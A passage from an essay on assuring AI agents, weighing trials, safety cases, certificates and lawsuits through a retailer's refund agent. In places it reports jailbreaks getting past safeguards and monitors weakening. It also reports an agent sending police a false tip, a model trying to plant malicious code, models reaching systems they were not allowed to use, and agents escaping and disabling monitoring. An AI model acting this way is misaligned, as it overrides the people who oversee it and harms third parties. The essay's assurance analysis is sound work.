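The retailer's trial therefore only just supports its claim about wrong refunds, because a single failure would have raised the limit to about 0.16%, or 79 a day. The same trial is poor evidence for the claim about disclosures, because its limit of 50 a day is more than 18,000 a year, and the retailer has accepted none. The agent may disclose information far less often, but the trial can't show that. More testing soon takes a lot of time. At two minutes a reply, checking 150,000 replies takes 5,000 hours. This is why the retailer's case relies on the restricted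 lookup to prevent disclosures.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. If the retailer had taken 300 emails and reworded each one ten times, the resulting 3,000 trials might provide little more information than the original 300. The true limit could then be close to 500 failures a day.

### Attackers and changed conditions

Even a well-chosen sample represents only the period it came from. If 1% of last year's emails were about partial deliveries, the trial would have included about 30 of them. Even if the agent handled all 30 correctly, its failure rate on such emails could be nearly 10%, or up to about 50 failures among the 500 that arrive on a normal day. If problems at a courier company raise the share of these emails to 20%, the unchanged agent will receive 10,000 a day and could fail on up to about 950.

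Clymer and colleagues call this distribution shift, and they separately warn about "black swans", inputs too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up in use. If one email in a million contains wording that tricks the agent, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including it. But an attacker who discovers the wording can send it as often as they like, so the failure rate on ordinary mail doesn't predict how often the agent will fail under attack.

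Skilled attackers can usually find a way around an AI system's safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. Its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation of models. That is a large improvement, but a few hours of work would still be worthwhile for a thief who could use the jailbreak to collect €200 repeatedly.

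The retailer can hire people to attack the agent, but if they can't break it, the retailer still won't know how often it would fail. The result would support a claim such as "two experts couldn't obtain a wrong refund in a week", which is useful mainly if real attackers are no more skilled or patient. The refund cap and the restricted lookup are better evidence of safety against attackers than any number of ordinary test emails, because they limit the damage if an attack succeeds.

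### When models become harder to monitor

Since tests can't anticipate everything, companies also monitor agents in use. A monitor, often another language model, reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the properties that make monitoring possible in the most advanced models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2 December that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

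Perhaps buyers should now give more weight to evidence about process, such as certificates and audits. Barrett and colleagues offer some support for this, arguing that product tests can never justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. They point out that aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about how an organisation works. Tests show little about who can alter the system next month, or whether staff feel free to report a problem.

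But a certificate doesn't become more informative when other evidence becomes less informative. If an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have raised the retailer's confidence from 50% to 55%, it still raises it only that much. It makes up a larger share of what the retailer knows because the retailer knows less. Some process evidence even becomes weaker. For example, a certificate showing that someone reviews incidents is weaker evidence of safety if monitors miss more of them.

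Weaker monitoring mostly leaves buyers knowing less, but it makes a few kinds of process evidence more valuable, such as evidence about how a developer trained and tested its model. If the developer trained the model to satisfy the same monitor that later gave it a clean record, that record means little. A buyer who can rule this out has more reason to trust the behavioural evidence that remains.

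*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes a way to combine the two kinds of evidence for AI in healthcare. A developer would show that the system's values, training and oversight are together consistent with good outcomes for patients, much as the maker of a medical product explains how it is supposed to work in the body. The paper also requires evidence, before and after release, that the system conforms to those values in practice. This requirement is right, because many drugs with a plausible mechanism fail in trials.

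The refund agent is easier to monitor than most agents because software can compare each refund with the order without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

### A prototype for assessing both process and outcomes

Kim and colleagues designed their assurance method so that outsiders could collect both kinds of evidence. They also wanted it to cover every stage of a system's life and everyone involved, give clear instructions, recommend specific improvements, and be backed by evidence that it works.

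The prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix lists who should do what at each stage, from deciding whether to use AI at all to monitoring the finished system. An interview guide has questions for each group, including managers, developers, users and people the system affects. Assessors use a maturity matrix to grade the process and the outcomes separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". They then use a report template to turn their findings into one of four overall grades, the lowest of which is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation".

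Kim and colleagues tried the method by interviewing four people who had worked on the document-tagging tool and seven involved with the housing tool. They learned that the firm had built the tagging tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, without properly consulting the intended users. One team member described it as "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Auditors certifying a management system might easily miss problems like these.

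Six experts who were shown the method mostly found it sound and thought trained assessors could use it. But one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment.

These are early results, and they mainly concern process. Kim and colleagues collected no data on either system's performance, so they never tried the part of the method that comes closest to measuring safety. They also didn't interview anyone who had applied for housing. They had used the tagging tool's problems to help design the matrix, so it is less impressive that the matrix then found faults in the tool, which the firm had already shut down. The accounting firm PwC, which could gain work from third-party assurance, sponsored the centre that funded the research. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that showing the method improves AI systems would take a randomised study over several years.

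### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case that took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case for the RAF Nimrod had missed the main dangers. He blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Preparing the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. The manufacturers wrote it without involving the crews and engineers at the aircraft's base, few of whom knew the document existed. They left 40%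 of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's, for arguing that equipment was safe when they should have examined how it might be unsafe. He also found that auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is open to much the same criticism.

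Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and another prominent critic, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite her work among studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases are an effective regulatory tool.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he again recommends that they be short and easy to understand, and that the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. He would rename them "risk cases" to remind the writers that they are managing risks, not assuming safety.

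The failure of the Nimrod safety case seems to be a common one, so it isn't enough to say that this particular case was badly done. An earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had heard similar complaints about bureaucratic safety cases written by outside consultants. Anyone who doubts ISO/IEC 42001 because no study links it to fewer AI errors should hold safety cases to the same standard.

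A safety case sets out its reasoning, which gives critics something specific to challenge. A buyer who disagrees with a certificate can't easily say which step was wrong, because the certificate states only a conclusion. But setting out the reasoning helps little unless somebody looks for the mistakes. Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators read a "risk case" against the system alongside each safety case.

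The retailer could give this job to someone from its customer-service team, who would probably notice that all five sub-claims could be true while the agent wrongly refused refunds to hundreds of customers a day. The retailer needs a sixth sub-claim, about how often the agent refuses refunds that customers are owed. It can check this against the same 3,000 emails if its staff work out what each customer should have received.

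## What goes wrong when compliance is accepted as assurance

A safety case takes weeks of work, and a busy buyer can use a certificate as an excuse not to start one. The damage can go beyond one bad purchase, because vendors and lawmakers adapt to what buyers accept.

### Buyers stop looking

SOC 2 spread because large customers began to demand it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes how this made a voluntary audit effectively compulsory without any law. But once a purchasing form has a box for the report, an employee can tick it without reading the report, and nobody is likely to blame them for following the form. Ticking the box takes a few seconds. Reading the refund agent's SOC 2 report closely enough to notice the two unapproved changes might take an afternoon, and checking 3,000 of the agent's replies takes about 100 hours.

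New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. Staff of the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had a workbook for these reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office, although it could have.

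The 17 problems are only potential violations, and the department is not a buyer. But it had access to more expertise than most buyers, and it seems to have accepted the existence of the audits as enough. Employers can make the same mistake with the tools they lease. DLA Piper, a law firm that would gain work from reviewing such audits, advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit meets the law's requirements.

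A company can check its own records for this problem. If the retailer's file on the refund agent contains the SOC 2 report but no questions to the vendor about it, probably nobody read the report.

### Developers work to the checklist

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a regulatory minimum can become the most that companies do. They compare AI to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one. An AI company that spends heavily on safety likewise can't charge more if customers can't tell that its product is safer, so it has little commercial reason to exceed the minimum that everyone checks. Investors can't tell either. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability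 to assess AI risks as good.

A minimum standard can reduce errors overall and still make the most careful vendors' products less safe. Suppose six vendors sell agents that make three wrong refunds per 1,000 emails, and four sell agents that make one per 5,000. A new standard allows at most one per 1,000, and every vendor moves to exactly that rate. The average falls from 1.88 wrong refunds per 1,000 emails to 1, but the four careful vendors' customers now get five times as many as before.

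The paper offers little direct evidence that AI companies relax in this way. Its analysis of ten standards, laws and other instruments shows only that the conditions for it exist. In that analysis, ISO/IEC 42001 was strong on independent assurance but required no evidence of a system's real-world benefits. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council and advocates a new kind of certification, so it has an interest in criticizing existing schemes.

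Under Local Law 144, auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't require any particular ratio, but US discrimination cases often use 0.8 as a rule of thumb. In *Null Compliance* (2024), the first published study of how employers responded to the law, nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. It's impossible to tell from the published audits whether developers adjusted their tools to get above 0.8, employers with worse results kept them private, or the tools were fair.

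The audits that Local Law 144 requires also cover only sex and race or ethnicity. The first US settlement over bias in hiring software, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants. That system could have had a perfect impact ratio for every group the audits cover.

An AI agent can also treat its instructions as a checklist. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to carry out example tasks on random web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. According to *Safe, as They See It*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. A false tip is arguably destructive, but the instructions did not mention ordinary forms. The police spam filter caught the tip.

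Results that cluster just above a pass mark are a warning sign, and so is a vendor whose recent improvements all correspond to audit findings. The retailer can ask the refund agent's vendor to name the last fault it fixed that no auditor had raised. A vendor that studies its own errors should have an answer ready, such as a change to how the agent handles partial deliveries.

### Assessments go stale

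Auditors return to ISO/IEC 42001 certificate holders about once a year. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At that rate, it would release about 30 between audits. Few vendors would adopt every model, and the pace may not last, but even a vendor that changes models every three months will have run several that the auditors never saw.

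Behaviour can change a lot from one model to the next. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Brinsa reports that when Anthropic replayed the situation, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and newer models between 0% and 13%. Anthropic doubts that the newer models did better because they recognised the test. The institute is less sure, because the newer models talked about being evaluated far more often in its own tests. Either way, Mythos 5's results would have been a poor guide to how the newer models behaved.

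An assessment can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. During cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed that month, its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a partner's configuration mistake had given them access. Any conclusion that relied on the models being isolated became wrong once that happened. Anthropic later wrote that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us".

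Brinsa, like Brundage and colleagues, wants approvals to reopen when the facts behind them change, and suggests matching the response to the change. A narrow change might need only a targeted check, while a large increase in autonomy should lead to an independent assessment. For the refund agent, that might mean:

| Change | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model or rewrites its instructions | Repeat the trial on 3,000 emails |
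| The agent gains a tool or permission, such as changing delivery addresses | Test what the agent could do with it, and check which system limits it |
| The refund limit rises from €200 to €1,000 | Recalculate the possible losses and test the new cap |
| Someone finds that the agent can reach a system it was supposed to be cut off from | Stop the agent until the cause is clear |
| Staff stop reviewing refunds above a certain amount | Ask for an independent assessment before the change |
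| Customers start writing in another language or about a new problem | Test a sample of the new emails |
| The vendor changes the wording of its help page | Nothing |

The vendor wouldn't know about a change in the retailer's mail, so the retailer has to watch for that one itself.

It's easy to miss that an assessment is out of date. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the New York department didn't routinely check whether employers had repeated their yearly audits. A buyer can compare the version number in a test report with the version now in use. If the vendor can't supply both numbers, the buyer should assume the report is out of date.

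### Legal weight runs ahead of evidence

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer complies by commissioning the audit, publishing the results and notifying applicants. The employer can therefore comply while using a tool that selects women half as often as men, although other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules largely leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

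Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit for software that another can use without one.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers examined the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used tools the law covers, or may have decided that theirs weren't covered, and others may have emailed their notices. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

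An employer whose audit shows a bad result also has a reason not to publish it, because publication might help someone bring a discrimination lawsuit. The study puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, based on $1,500 a day, while a lawsuit could cost far more.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department says that it has limited resources and that there is no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring when most of the test calls never reached it. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints.

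The EU's presumption of conformity carries a similar risk as long as the only harmonised standard covers quality management. The warning sign is a law or contract that lists documents to produce but specifies no result that would count as a failure.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Public statements about safety can also become grounds for legal action. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI's repeated public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments were misleading. According to the complaint, OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed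 signs that its agents had escaped.

California says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers are right, a customer who relied on OpenAI's public record would have known of at most a third of the incidents.

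OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. He said that since the break-in it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But in its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by withholding details of the incidents.

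These are allegations, and OpenAI's point about other labs has some support. In the same month, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI under the same state law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). But if OpenAI told the public that its test environments were secure when it had reason to doubt this, other labs' similar problems are not much of a defence.

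The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum penalty would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The maximum would be much larger if the court counted each person misled.

Suits like this can make companies more careful about what they promise, but may also make companies less willing to disclose problems. Bonta supported his case partly with OpenAI's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a company that documents its system's weaknesses helps plaintiffs build a case against it, while a competitor that publishes little avoids this risk. Courts could reduce the problem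 by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

### Penalties for false compliance claims

Florida, like California, treats safety claims as a consumer protection matter. The state Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings while marketing ChatGPT. US federal authorities have also penalised companies for false claims about conformity.

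In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

The False Claims Act allows the US government to recover money from people who knowingly make false claims for payment. In January 2021, the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 for its security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. It didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In 2025, the US Justice Department announced that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle a case under the Act.

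These cases punish companies for false statements about conformity. If the refund agent's vendor has its certificate and describes it correctly, neither kind of case would help a retailer whose agent pays the wrong people. A contractual guarantee against wrong refunds would protect the retailer better.

### The case for compliance

Without compliance audits, many buyers would do very little checking, which critics of compliance can underestimate. A small shop can't send engineers to inspect a software company, and the company wouldn't let them in. If 500 customers each spent 100 hours checking the same vendor's access controls, they would spend 50,000 hours on work that one competent auditor could do once for all of them. The auditor can also see records that the vendor wouldn't show to all those customers.

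Despite their criticism, Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that an organisation that meets ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements and NIST's risk management framework has done significant governance work, which they consider a "usable baseline" to build on. A vendor that has never listed its risks or decided who responds to incidents probably has more basic problems than one that has done both.

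Standards also make vendors easier to compare. SOC 2 reports that cover security all address the same criteria, whereas one vendor's responsible-AI principles may have almost nothing in common with another's. Comparison can still be difficult in practice. Metaxa (2025) and co-authors collected all 116 public Local Law 144 audits they knew of, and had extensive trouble finding them and extracting information. But without the law, most of those audits would probably not exist.

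An outside requirement can also remain in force after a company's enthusiasm fades. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division. A company can make such changes without customers noticing, but one with a certificate has to explain to an auditor each year who now does the work. Once a company publicly commits to a standard, a customer or regulator also has something to enforce. To avoid a penalty for its score, MORSECORP would have had to report it honestly.

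Finally, audits lead organisations to fix problems, because they have to correct major failures to get a certificate. The refund agent's vendor may not have known that engineers were skipping approvals until the accountant checked. The US study of workplace safety certificates suggests that such improvements can reduce harm.

These are good reasons to ask for certificates, but whether a certificate helps a buyer depends on what the buyer would have done without it. A retailer that would never have tested the agent gains a little information and perhaps a better-run vendor, while one that cancels its trial because the vendor is certified gives up much stronger evidence than the certificate provides. Accepting compliance as assurance is therefore most dangerous for the buyers most able to do their own checks, because they give up the most evidence if they stop.

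### Remedies and their limits

Reassessing the system after important changes is the most direct remedy for stale evidence. This needn't take the retailer much work. Most of the work in its trial was deciding the right refund for each of the 3,000 emails, and it can reuse those answers when the vendor changes the model. It should keep the emails secret and replace some of them regularly, or the vendor could tune the agent to pass.

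Reassessment is harder for outside auditors. If every change needed a new audit, vendors might delay security fixes, so somebody has to decide which changes require one. Brinsa wants the criteria published in advance because vendors would like to make that decision themselves. Auditors also need access each time. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK AI Security Institute access beforehand, although the institute had tested the model's predecessor. Anthropic hasn't explained why.

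Continuous monitoring catches faults that appear between assessments. The retailer's software can compare every refund with the order, and staff can review 100 refusals a week to look for customers who were owed money. If 5% of refusals were wrong, staff would almost certainly find at least one in the first week. But monitoring can fail when the agent can interfere with it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The retailer should therefore run its checks on a system the agent can't change. It should also keep its own count of incidents, since a vendor may disclose only some of them.

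Another remedy would make certifiers liable for careless certificates. An auditor who had to pay for a customer's losses would have a strong reason to look harder, even though the vendor pays the fee. But those losses can be far larger than the fee. Suppose a certifier guarantees that the agent makes fewer than one wrong refund per 1,000 emails, and there is a 5% chance that a bad agent passes the audit and costs the retailer €3.65 million over a year. The guarantee would cost the certifier an expected €182,500. A certifier that charges €20,000 for an audit would have to raise its price about tenfold, cap its liability or certify something narrower. It might also refuse to assess new products, including good ones. Liability limited to negligence would cost less, but the retailer would have to prove that a competent auditor would have found the fault.

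Insurance can spread that cost. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which links certification to insurance. In October 2026, AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

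A certification scheme for agents is more relevant to the retailer's question than a certificate for a management system. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes also has a reason to find out which tests predict them, though a company that sells certificates still has an incentive to issue many certificates. Before relying on the certificate, the retailer should ask which version of the agent the assessors tested, whether they counted wrong refunds and refusals, and what score the agent would have needed to pass.

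Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose tiered certification, with higher tiers for systems that can show stronger evidence of real-world benefits, so that companies have a reason to exceed the minimum. A vendor could still aim for the lowest score that earns each tier, but customers could see which tier it had reached. Measuring outcomes isn't enough by itself, as Local Law 144 shows. Its auditors measure a real outcome, the rate at which a tool selects different groups, but the law has no pass mark and employers largely decide whether it applies to them.

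Insurance claims could eventually provide some of the missing data on whether AI certificates predict safety. If AIUC published how often certified and uncertified agents led to claims, buyers could estimate the certificate's likelihood ratio. They would need to compare similar agents with similar cover. Otherwise, the figure could be as impressive, and as hard to interpret, as the 92% for Cyber Essentials.
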